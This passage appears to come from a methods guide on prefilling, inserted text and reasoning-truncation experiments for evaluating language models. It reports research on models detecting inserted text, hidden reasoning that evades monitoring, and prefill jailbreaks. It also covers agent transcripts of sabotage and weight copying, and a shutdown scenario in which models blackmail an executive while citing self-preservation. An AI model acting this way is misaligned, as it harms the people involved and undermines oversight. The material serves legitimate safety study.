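If the list isn't empty, the numbers could come from the distribution before or after blocking. The name of a required field is a convenient test because the schema fixes it. A logprob of exactly 0 for every token in the name suggests that the API reports rescaled probabilities. Values clearly below 0 suggest that it reports the model's original ones. In the example, the probability of "yes" would be 0.14 if rescaled and 0.10 if not.

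## Moving the partial text to another place in the conversation

Constrained decoding can force the output to start with given text, but on hosted models that text usually ends up inside JSON or a tool argument. An experimenter who needs ordinary prose can instead move the partial text to a place where the API still accepts it: an earlier assistant turn, a quotation in a user message, or the user's own words.

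Given a prompt x and partial text p, direct prefilling samples the rest of the reply, r, from P(r | x, p). Moving p keeps its words but changes the tokens around them, so the replies follow a different distribution. Discarding some replies can't correct this, because they all come from the altered conversation. The examples below use the question "Coffee or tea?" and the partial reply "I prefer coffee because I".

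### Past-turn insertion

The request contains a user message, "Coffee or tea?"; an invented assistant reply, "I prefer coffee because I like the smell in the morning"; and a second user message, "If you had to give one final answer, what would you go with?" The experimenter measures the model's reply to the last message.

The main change is that the template closes the assistant turn by putting an end-of-turn token after the invented reply, so the model no longer has a sentence to finish. In a direct prefill, grammar makes the next few words likely to give a reason for liking coffee, whereas after a closed turn the model can agree, hedge or choose tea without writing an awkward sentence.

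The experimenter also has to complete the partial text. A closed turn that stops at "because I" looks like a broken reply, and the model may repair it or apologise. But a completed sentence can commit the assistant to coffee more firmly than the original five words, so the endings should be similar in length and strength across the experiment.

The follow-up question can also change the result. Asking for a "final answer" invites the model to reconsider, while asking "Why?" presupposes the earlier answer. As a control, the experimenter can let the model answer "Coffee or tea?" itself, ask the same follow-up and count how often it changes its answer.

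Putting a short stem such as "Answer:" in a past assistant turn can't replace prefilling it. That turn is closed, so the next token's probability reflects how the model responds to an empty answer, not how it would complete the stem.

Past-turn insertion suits AI agents much better. An agent's transcript already consists of finished assistant turns with tool results between them, so an experimenter can cut the transcript after a tool result and let the model write the next turn. Because no turn is left unfinished, models that reject prefilling accept the request, subject to the limits on editing turns that come before reasoning blocks. For this kind of test, past-turn insertion is the original method rather than a substitute for prefilling.

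### Quoted continuation

In a quoted continuation, the experimenter puts the partial reply inside a user message and asks the model to carry on from it:

> Here is the beginning of an answer to the question "Coffee or tea?": "I prefer coffee because I". Write the rest of the answer, starting with the very next word. Don't repeat the beginning or add comments.

Quoted continuation keeps the text unfinished, but it replaces the original question with a writing task, where a good response follows on from the given text. A model that normally chooses tea can therefore argue for coffee without contradicting itself. As a result, this method will probably understate how often the model returns to its own view.

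The start of the reply needs the same checks as an instructed prefix, because the model may repeat the quotation, add a preamble or put its words in quotation marks. The continuation also begins a new turn, so its first token will probably be "like" without the leading space it would have after a direct prefill. An experimenter who reads logprobs should add the probabilities of the two versions.

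The message can attribute the partial text to someone or leave its author unspecified. "An answer", "your answer" and "a student's answer" are three different prompts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports a large difference between two such framings when two Qwen models judged the truth of their own earlier replies. One prompt presented the reply as another model's work, and the other was a follow-up question about the model's "last response".

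The judgements were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful replies that the model called untruthful and the share of truthful replies that it accepted. Guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 86% when the reply seemed to come from another model and 75% when it was the model's own. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 83% and 34%. It said it had made false statements in 21% of its untruthful replies and 52% of its truthful ones. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the apparent author may not explain the whole gap, but an experimenter who quotes a reply should expect the framing to matter.

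### Text in the user's voice

The partial text can also be presented as the user's opinion. The user message might read, "I prefer coffee because I like the smell in the morning. Which would you choose, coffee or tea?" The wording is almost the same as in the past-turn example, but the apparent author is now the user. A model that chooses coffee may be agreeing with the user, while one that chooses tea hasn't reversed itself, because the assistant never took a position. The request therefore measures how much a user's stated view influences the model, rather than how consistent the model is with its own text.

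With an open-weight model, the experimenter can also leave the user's turn open after "because I", so that the model writes the rest of the user's message. Some researchers use this kind of user prefill to look for information that a model withholds as the assistant. Developers train models mostly on assistant turns, so a habit such as refusing a topic might be weaker in the user's turn. Hosted chat APIs close every user message, so the method doesn't work with them.

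### Assistant, user and plain text on censored models

Casademunt and colleagues compared these positions using open-weight models from Chinese developers. These models often give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. The test has 90 questions and over 1,500 facts extracted from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each method produced ten replies per question with reasoning off, and another model gave each reply an honesty score from 0 to 100 based on its accuracy and completeness.

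The assistant prefill turned the question into the start of a statement for the model to finish. The user prefill came after the model's answer and opened the user's next turn with "No," and a similar statement. Plain-text completion used no chat template. Its input was a document about a censored AI's evasive answer, ending where an "unbiased" AI's answer would begin.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: replies with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: replies with a falsehood |
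|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Assistant prefill | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| User prefill | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Plain-text completion | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |

Prefilling almost the same words raised Qwen3-32B's honesty score by about 11 points in the assistant's turn but lowered it by 5 in the user's turn. Much of the difference arises because, in the transcripts, the model usually finished the user's sentence and then wrote an assistant reply, which was still censored. The user-prefill score therefore mostly measures a fresh answer to an objection rather than a continuation of the partial text.

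The low share of falsehoods for Qwen3-VL-8B under the user prefill is also misleading, because the model tended to stop after a few words and so had little chance to state anything false. It mentioned only 9% of the facts, compared with 14% in ordinary replies.

Plain-text completion scored highest, and it also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 15.3 to 82.6 and Qwen3.5-397B from 27.1 to 75.6, although the ordinary replies from these two used reasoning. But this method both removes the chat template and tells the model that the next speaker is unbiased. Casademunt and colleagues think the second change is very effective by itself. Plain-text completion suited their purpose of finding out what the models know, but it would poorly estimate how the assistant continues an exact opening.

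### Do models notice inserted text?

Prefilling and past-turn insertion both put words into the model's own turns. If the model can tell that it didn't write them, it may behave differently than if it had. The ability to tell is called prefill awareness, and the main study of it is a June 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues.

The researchers needed questions that a model has a view on but no strong reason to refuse. A model that backs away from a text about seizing power may be reacting to the content, regardless of who wrote it. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 harmless questions such as "Mountains or beaches?", and removing duplicates left 1,527. The researchers tested seven paraphrases of each question and kept the question for a model only if the model made the same choice all seven times. Eight models had enough stable preferences, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 652.

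The researchers inserted text in three ways: the short direct prefill described earlier, a complete past turn followed by the "final answer" question, and unfinished reasoning before the answer. The text argued either for the model's usual choice or against it. They then scored two things separately:

- **Resistance.** GPT-5 judged whether the model's final position departed from the inserted text.
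- **Detection.** A further question asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and the model had to choose between "me" and "not me" without reasoning.

When the text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 detected insertions with a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, depending on the kind of insertion. A model that always answered "me" would score 50%. Because Opus 4.5 never flagged its own untouched replies, these scores mean that it caught about 9% to 35% of the insertions.

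| Text inserted into Opus 4.5 | Flagged, in total | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply (direct prefilling) | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| Unfinished reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |

With direct prefilling, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but followed it anyway more than twice as often as it resisted the text without flagging it. With past-turn insertion, it returned to its own preference without flagging the text seven times as often as it flagged the text and followed it. In one case, the inserted turn recommended upbeat pop as background music, and the model's final answer was "Lo-fi beats", with no mention of the change.

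An experimenter who moves from direct prefilling to past-turn insertion would therefore see fewer flags and more reversals, and could draw opposite conclusions depending on which of the two the study counts. The follow-up question probably contributes to the reversals by giving the model a natural opportunity to change its answer. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08), so neither score can be used to estimate the other.

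The results also depend heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing, while Sonnet 4.5 flagged 66% of the direct prefills that opposed its preference.

### Style, opinion and the wording of the question

Opus 4.5's detection score seems to depend on whether the inserted text matches its style, and its resistance score on whether the text matches its preference. The odds of resistance were about 32 times higher when the text argued against that preference than when it argued for it. Having another model rephrase the text while keeping its arguments made the odds of detection almost five times higher but had little effect on resistance.

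Experimenters can reduce detection by matching the inserted text to the model's own style. Wang and colleagues had each model write its own insertions, and in one test they also gave it five of its ordinary replies as style examples. Detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 35% to 0% for direct prefills and from 9% to 0% for past turns. Resistance also fell, but by less.

Detection rates depend just as much on the wording of the detection question. When the question asked only whether the model had written every word, Opus 4.5 detected fewer insertions. When the model could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on past turns rose from close to chance to around 70%. The detection rates of 9% to 35% therefore underestimate what the model can detect, and rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same question.

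A warning in the system prompt that some assistant text might be inserted raised detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the share of replies that moved away from an earlier answer the model had actually given also rose, from 1% to 12%.

Wang and colleagues asked about insertion after the model had given its final answer, which may inflate detection for past turns. When Opus 4.5 flagged a past turn, it mentioned a contradiction within the conversation in its reasoning half of the time. If the inserted turn says pop and the model has just said lo-fi, the model can infer from the contradiction that it didn't write the earlier text. Asking the detection question in a separate copy of the conversation, before the model answers again, would avoid this.

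Resistance is even harder to interpret on more serious subjects. On 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 49% on harmless questions. Yet its balanced accuracy in detecting the insertions was only 53%, compared with 67% on the harmless questions. It usually blamed the question or called the inserted text its own mistake. Even frequent resistance is therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed an insertion.

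*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) reports that when replies began with prefilled text written to defeat refusals, ten open-weight models still described an average of 25.3% of them as intended. Asking the models about tampering instead of intention changed their answers.

### Agent transcripts and a hidden tag

Wang and colleagues also tested longer transcripts, which are closer to real safety evaluations. In one test, they took 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission. They cut each one shortly before another harmful step and let the tested model write the next turn. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour in about 94% of cases.

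The researchers then asked each model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. This is a problem for the evaluation, because a model may stop when it knows the earlier actions aren't its own, but continue a plan it had started itself. However, the 88% has no control, because researchers can't easily get the same models to misbehave this badly on their own. Without genuine transcripts, they can't measure how often a model would disown its real misbehaviour.

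Ordinary transcripts do allow a control, and the researchers collected harmless ones from six models, including casual chats and attempts at SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. They asked models to tell their own transcripts from those of other models. With the original wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on SWE-bench and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on SWE-bench and 74% on chats. When the question didn't mention insertion, Opus 4.5's accuracy on SWE-bench fell to 54%.

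Some of the apparent recognition came from cues unrelated to authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it had succeeded. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful fix written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

Another cue came from a fault in the testing software. The researchers used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, which saves an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message. When Inspect reloaded a saved conversation and sent it to certain other providers, it added that identifier to the end of the assistant's text as a tag full of encoded characters. The tag appeared in the raw API request but not in Inspect's transcript viewer, so a person checking the conversation in the viewer would have missed it. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave the tag as its reason for answering "not me".

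On chat logs, Opus 4.5's rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On SWE-bench, the rate was slightly lower with the tags (43% compared with 51%), in samples of only 47, and on the remaining harmless transcripts it barely changed. Unintended details in a saved transcript can therefore reveal its origin. Before running an experiment, the experimenter should compare the raw requests for an inserted conversation and a genuine one, including spaces, message identifiers and the format of tool calls.

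Replaying transcripts from different agents also mixes authorship with differences in tasks and tools. To remove those differences, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations and replaced one assistant turn with text from another source. The models rated how likely it was that the turn was foreign. Opus 4.6 did best. It would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. A normal-looking continuation therefore doesn't show that the model accepted the inserted turn as its own.

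### How models respond to their own writing

Awareness can affect a continuation even if the model never mentions it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, the spread of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ P(v) × ln P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two.

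Researchers had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read replies to 20 prompts, some its own and some by four other models, and recorded the entropy after every token. Each reply appeared as an assistant turn, as a user turn and as text without a template. Llama's entropy was lower on its own replies in all three forms, and lowest when they were in the assistant turn. The base model, which had no chat training, showed almost no difference in entropy between its own text and the others'. When the researchers repeated the test with every pairing of five chat models, each model's entropy was lowest on its own replies.

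The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at around 70 billion. In a model family released at successive stages of training, the effect first appeared after training on example replies, and only in the assistant turn. Later training extended it to the other forms.

These results are relevant to every procedure in this section because moving a text from the assistant's turn to the user's can make a model less certain of what comes next, even if the wording is the same. Inserting text by another author can have the same effect in either turn. The researchers measured entropy while the models read finished replies. This is close to a user prefill but less close to a quoted continuation, where the model starts a new turn after reading.

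Another experiment used short prefixes that the model hadn't planned to write. One prompt asked Llama's chat model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and another asked it to describe haggis. Both replies started with the prefix "Haggis is". In all eight such pairs, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open question. The base model showed the opposite pattern. Without a prefix, the chat model usually chose the same topic each time it answered the open question, which suggests that it had settled on a topic before writing and that the prefix disrupted this plan.

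Llama could also report such prefixes when instructed to in a system prompt. In the five topics where short prefixes reliably triggered detection, it assigned the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the model's internal record of the open question with its record of the specific one, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model was apparently comparing the prefix with a plan it had formed while reading the question.

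*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result in Claude models. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". In the next message, he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident. When Lindsey added an internal representation of the random word to the model's activity before the forced answer, the model called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding the same representation only after the forced answer, while the model read the question, had no similar effect.

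The first half of that experiment is past-turn insertion, because the forced word is a complete assistant turn. Anyone can run it on a current hosted model, including one that rejects prefilling. The second half requires access to the model's internal activity.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's reply with an unrelated word such as "scarf" while the model was still writing. In 10,100 trials on each of 19 open-weight models, the words that followed became less predictable to every model. Between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, but models attributed it to a typo, a joke or the user, and fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that something had replaced a word. The drop in predictability shows that a count of explicit complaints would miss most of the disturbance. It doesn't show that a model recognised the interference, because an unrelated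 word would make any text harder to predict.

### Direct prefilling as a reference

Even if models can notice prefills, direct prefilling is still exact for one target quantity, P(r | x, p), because the next-token distribution depends on the tokens and not on who wrote them. If Llama had generated "Haggis is" itself after the open question, it would have been in the same internal state and given every continuation the same probability. It would presumably also have reported a prefill, wrongly, because it detects text that it was unlikely to write. Any effect of this detection on the continuation is part of P(r | x, p).

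The difficulty comes when the experimenter uses one prefix to represent a whole kind of behaviour. Suppose the question is how often a model carries on with a harmful plan after starting one by itself. There are many openings p with which it could start, and the rate is

Σ P(p | x) × P(carries on | x, p) ÷ Σ P(p | x), with both sums over all such openings

Direct prefilling gives the correct value of P(carries on | x, p) for each opening p. But the weights P(p | x) come from the model, and an experimenter who writes the openings changes them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 99% of the model's own harmful openings are in its usual style and it carries on from them 40% of the time, while the other 1% sound like a different author and it carries on from them only 5% of the time. The true rate is about 40%, but a test that uses only openings that sound like a different author would give 5%,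 making the model look much safer than it is.

Direct prefilling is thus an imperfect reference for this target, so a substitute that disagrees with it isn't necessarily worse. Past-turn insertion has the same weakness, because the experimenter still chooses the text. Openings in the model's own style bring the weights closer to the true ones, as the fall in detection from 35% to 0% suggests, but they can't correct the weights fully if the model almost never starts such a plan. The problem doesn't arise for a neutral stem such as "Answer:", because there is only one opening.

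## Suppressing or continuing the model's reasoning

A prefilled stem such as "Answer:" also keeps the model from working through a problem before it answers. Safety researchers use this to measure how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, because reading that reasoning is one way to catch a model with harmful plans. Other experiments cut or edit a model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes. Both kinds of experiment are much harder on newer commercial models, which don't accept prefills and often do hidden reasoning that the experimenter can't switch off.

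### Getting an immediate answer

Switching off reasoning and prefilling "Answer:" prevents the model from writing any steps before that word. It can still reason afterwards, so the experimenter should score only the first answer or limit the reply to a few tokens.

Switching reasoning off in the API's settings removes the separate block of reasoning, but the model can still work through the problem in its visible reply. *Thinking Inertia* measured how often this happens with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash (at its minimal setting), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three Qwen models, using GPT-5.5 to judge whether each reply contained reasoning before the answer. The researchers then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." On the Qwen and DeepSeek models, they also tried prefilling "The answer is" and the start of a box for the answer. In the table, the first two columns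 of figures cover all six models, and the accuracy columns cover the four tested with prefilling.

| Question type | Visible reasoning, setting off | Visible reasoning, with instruction | Accuracy, setting off | Accuracy, with instruction | Accuracy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
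| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

On the open-ended questions, an experimenter who relied on the instruction would have estimated the models' accuracy without reasoning at 71.6%, more than twice the accuracy measured with the prefill. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap, because only the first boxed answer counted, and after the prefill models sometimes left the box empty, reasoned inside it or corrected the answer later.

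The question's format also affects how often a model answers immediately. On the same mathematical questions, Qwen3-32B replied with only an answer 10.5% of the time when it had options to choose from, 62.5% when it had to say whether a proposed answer was right, and never when it had to produce the answer itself. A yes-or-no version therefore makes an immediate answer much more likely, but it tests whether the model can check an answer rather than find one.

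### Discarding replies that reason

Discarding replies that contain reasoning despite the instruction can be misleading, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) show in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested whether meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, helps 13 models answer arithmetic questions without reasoning. The system prompt told the models to answer immediately, but when Claude Opus 4.5 had to write the filler itself, it still wrote out its reasoning in 61% of replies. Prefilling the answer stem cut this to 0.2–0.3%.

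The 39% of replies that complied without the prefill had an accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 57–58% for the prefilled runs. Baherwani and colleagues explain that models tend to reason on harder problems, so discarding the replies that reasoned leaves the easier problems. By the same bounds as for instructed prefixes, a compliance rate of 0.389 means that accuracy over all the problems could be anywhere from 26% to 87%, which includes the prefilled results.

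Opus 4.6 doesn't accept a prefill, and it reasoned in 90% of replies. It was correct in 91% of the rest, so its accuracy across all questions without reasoning could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. With another set-up, it still reasoned in 68% of replies. In the main results, filler appears to raise Opus 4.6's accuracy by 30 points, the largest gain for any model, but Baherwani and colleagues mark the figure with an asterisk because of this selection effect. The figure is very weak evidence of what filler does for that model.

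On models that accept a reasoning-off setting, a schema with a single integer field is the closest substitute for the stem, because it prevents the model from writing any words before the number. The schema adds its own tokens and, on Claude, a format instruction. Even meaningless tokens can affect accuracy. Counting to 100 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. The text between the question and the answer, including field names and preambles, should therefore be identical in every condition.

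### Checking the token count

A short reply isn't evidence that the model didn't reason. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, reports a reply that consisted of a single number but used several hundred hidden reasoning tokens. Several models sold as reasoning models used none in an ordinary request, while others used thousands. The experimenter has to check the usage data for every reply:

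1. Read the reasoning-token count if the API returns one. If the field is missing, record it as unknown, not as zero.
2. Count the tokens in the visible text with the provider's tokenizer or token-counting service, and subtract them from the output tokens in the usage data. A trivial reply, such as one word, shows how many extra tokens the format itself uses. A much larger remainder suggests hidden text.
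3. Read the reason the reply stopped. A reply that reached its length limit but contains only a few visible tokens probably spent the rest on something else.

Huang and Zhang (2026) found a problem through the last check in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of how eleven commercial models respond when a user disputes their answer. They ran nine of the models with reasoning off, minimal or absent, but 892 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's arithmetic replies still stopped at the length limit, some with a reported output of only 3 tokens. They couldn't rule out hidden computation, so they kept the results for the most affected conditions out of their headline findings.

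A low token limit also doesn't reliably prevent hidden reasoning. In the economics exam, Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent sometimes returned more than 20,000 tokens under a limit of 8,000, because its reasoning didn't count towards the limit.

Surprisingly good results are another reason to check the token counts. With reasoning disabled through OpenRouter, GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 may be that much better at mental arithmetic, but hidden reasoning could also explain the jump.

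### When reasoning can't be turned off

On Opus 5.5 and the Fable models, an experimenter can only request the lowest effort and measure how much reasoning remains. Keeping only the replies with no reasoning tokens reintroduces the selection effect, because these models are most likely to skip reasoning on easy questions. Zero-token replies are useful for questions on which the model never reasons. For other questions, the experimenter can report bounds, or describe the condition as "lowest effort" and give the median and range of reasoning tokens.

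Results at the lowest reasoning effort can support a claim that a model can't solve a problem without reasoning, but not a claim that it can. If the model gets the problem wrong even after hidden reasoning, it would probably also get it wrong without any, since reasoning usually helps. A correct answer may have depended on the hidden reasoning, so it doesn't show that the model could have answered immediately.

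Reasoning also affects comparisons over time. Suppose Opus 4.5 scores 46% after a prefilled stem and Opus 5.5 scores 80% at lowest effort. The 34-point difference mixes the newer model's ability with any gain from reasoning. Running both models at low effort with reasoning allowed would be fairer, but it would no longer measure immediate answers.

### Truncating reasoning and adding mistakes

Reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. The classic tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who used a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. It answered questions from eight multiple-choice tests, with 100 samples of written reasoning for each question. The truncation test then went as follows:

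1. Cut the reasoning after its first sentence, and leave it in the assistant's turn.
2. Add a user message asking for the single most likely answer.
3. Prefill "The single, most likely answer is (" and read the probability of each letter.
4. Repeat with the cut after each later sentence, and count how often the answer matches the one after the full reasoning.

If the model gives the same answer wherever its reasoning is cut off, it had probably settled on that answer before writing the reasoning. In the added-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the tested model continued from there before answering. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The error changed 24% to 20%. The tested model then calculated a total of 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead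 of the correct 7.2%.

Lanham and colleagues gave each type of change to the reasoning a score, which is 0 if the change never affects the answer and higher the more often it does. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the score was 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for added mistakes. On the easier of two school science tests, the scores were 0.02 and 0.07. Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% on the three easiest tests.

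The scores were only weakly related to whether reasoning improved accuracy. On a logic test, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other test except AQuA. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped several of the newer models they tested.

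Later work uses a finer measure. For an answer a, a question q and reasoning sentences r₁ to r_n, *LIFT* (2025) scores the truncation before sentence i as

log P(a | q, r₁ … r_n) − log P(a | q, r₁ … r_{i−1})

If the answer has probability 0.9 after the full reasoning and 0.3 after the first two sentences, the score for cutting at the third sentence is ln 3, or about 1.1. This measure detects a change in probability even if the most likely answer stays the same, but it requires logprobs as well as control over the reasoning.

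The position of the cut matters because current models often keep writing after they have found the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41–52% of the reasoning tokens of five models came after a trial answer first matched the final one. Cutting only the last third of such reasoning will usually leave the answer unchanged, even if the model needed the first half to solve the problem.

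Part of the 2023 truncation test still works without prefilling because it uses past-turn insertion. The test puts the shortened reasoning in a finished assistant turn and follows it with a user question. Current models that allow reasoning to be turned off accept the same conversation, and a schema can replace the stem before the answer letter. The added-mistake test is harder to transfer because the model has to continue its own turn from the altered sentence. Both tests use reasoning that the model wrote in its visible reply, not the hidden reasoning that newer models produce.

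### Resampling reasoning sentence by sentence

Changing a sentence and sampling one continuation gives a noisy result, since the model could have continued in many other ways. *Thought Anchors* (2025) instead restarts the reasoning many times from the beginning of each sentence and compares the resulting answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied this method to a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair.

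The researchers collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models. For every sentence, they generated 100 new continuations from the text before it. They measured the sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of outcomes when the sentence stayed in place and the distribution when the continuation replaced it with something different in meaning. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

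Models often come back to an idea after an experimenter removes it, so the researchers also kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001–0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect, although someone who only read the reasoning could easily have concluded that self-preservation caused the blackmail.

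Macar and colleagues then tested whether a sentence written by an experimenter has the same effect as one the model produces itself. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were written by hand, and others came from another model's reasoning or the same model's reasoning in a different context. To get sentences the model produced itself, they sampled many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

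The table shows what happened in the text immediately around the insertion. The remaining replies acknowledged the sentence without changing the plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
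| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The immediate differences were modest, especially in how often the plan changed in the blackmail scenario, but the final outcomes differed much more. Resampled sentences reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%, while the effects of the other three kinds of sentence clustered near zero. A null result from a hand-written edit is therefore weak evidence that an idea plays no part in the model's decision.

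The comparison matches sentences by general meaning but not by strength, and a resampled sentence expressing doubt might also commit the model to a milder plan. Some of the advantage could then come from what the sentence says rather than from the model having produced it. Matching the two kinds of sentence for strength would help separate these explanations.

Resuming reasoning in a different prompt can also reveal influences that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two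 sentences, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more sentences, which suggests that the hint had slightly biased many steps.

These methods take a lot of compute. Running 100 continuations from each sentence of a 50-sentence chain takes 5,000 runs, and 20 such chains take 100,000 runs per model. The researchers consider this the approach's main limitation. On a hosted model with hidden reasoning, the experimenter can't choose where the continuations start.

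### Visible thinking tags

A common workaround is to have the model reason inside thinking tags in its ordinary reply, where the experimenter can read and cut the text. Wang and colleagues did this for closed models whose native reasoning they couldn't prefill. They switched native reasoning off, opened a thinking tag in the visible reply and prefilled the inserted reasoning after it, so they still needed to prefill the reply. The audit instruction that had the target model start a thought about its long-term goals also required prefilling. The auditor was told to persuade the target to use thinking tags by saying that users wouldn't see them.

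Without prefilling, the experimenter has to ask the model to write the tags. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has models write each step of their reasoning in a tagged block. When a model finds a mistake in a step, the software appends the steps before it to the original prompt and generates the rest again. This works for correcting errors, but as a measurement it has the same problem as any method that moves text into the prompt, because the model reads the steps as part of a request and not as its own unfinished reasoning.

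A control can separate the effect of cutting the reasoning from the effect of moving it. The experimenter moves the complete tagged reasoning to the new position and asks for an answer, then does the same with the shortened version. If the answer matches the original 92% of the time with the complete text and 70% with the shortened one, cutting accounts for 22 points of the 30-point drop, and the other 8 come from moving the text and ordinary variation between samples.

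Even a well-controlled test of tagged text differs from a test of native reasoning:

- The tagged text is part of a reply to the user, and the model writes it because the prompt asks for an explanation. It may therefore choose different steps, leave out false starts or write much less.
- If native reasoning is still on, the model may solve the problem in hidden text and then write a tidy account inside the tags. Cutting that account wouldn't remove the reasoning that produced the answer.

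The second problem is unavoidable on Opus 5.5 and the Fable models. If a test shows that the answer from one of these models doesn't depend on the tagged text, the model may simply have done its reasoning outside that text.

Results also become hard to compare if a study mixes native reasoning with prompted explanations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) turned on native reasoning through the API where it was available and guided the other models by asking for tagged explanations up to a token limit. This is a sensible way to let every model reason, but a difference between two models could come from the kind of reasoning they used.

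Asking Claude for its reasoning can also lead to refusals. Anthropic has a refusal category called `reasoning_extraction`, so experimenters should record the category of each refusal.

### What remains possible on hosted models

With some hosted models, the experimenter can keep or remove a whole record of hidden reasoning between turns without reading it. Huang and Zhang did this with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning can't be turned off. In their main runs, they sent back the encrypted record from the model's first answer, followed by the user's objection. In a test, they left out the record and kept everything else the same.

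On the six questions where the model was least certain, it changed its answer in 8 of 360 replies to an objection when it lacked the record of its earlier reasoning, and in none when it had the record. All eight changes came from three questions, and a test that treated each question as one observation found no significant difference (p = 0.25). The method is a crude truncation test with only one possible cut. It tests whether earlier reasoning helps the model keep its answer, not whether that reasoning produced the answer.

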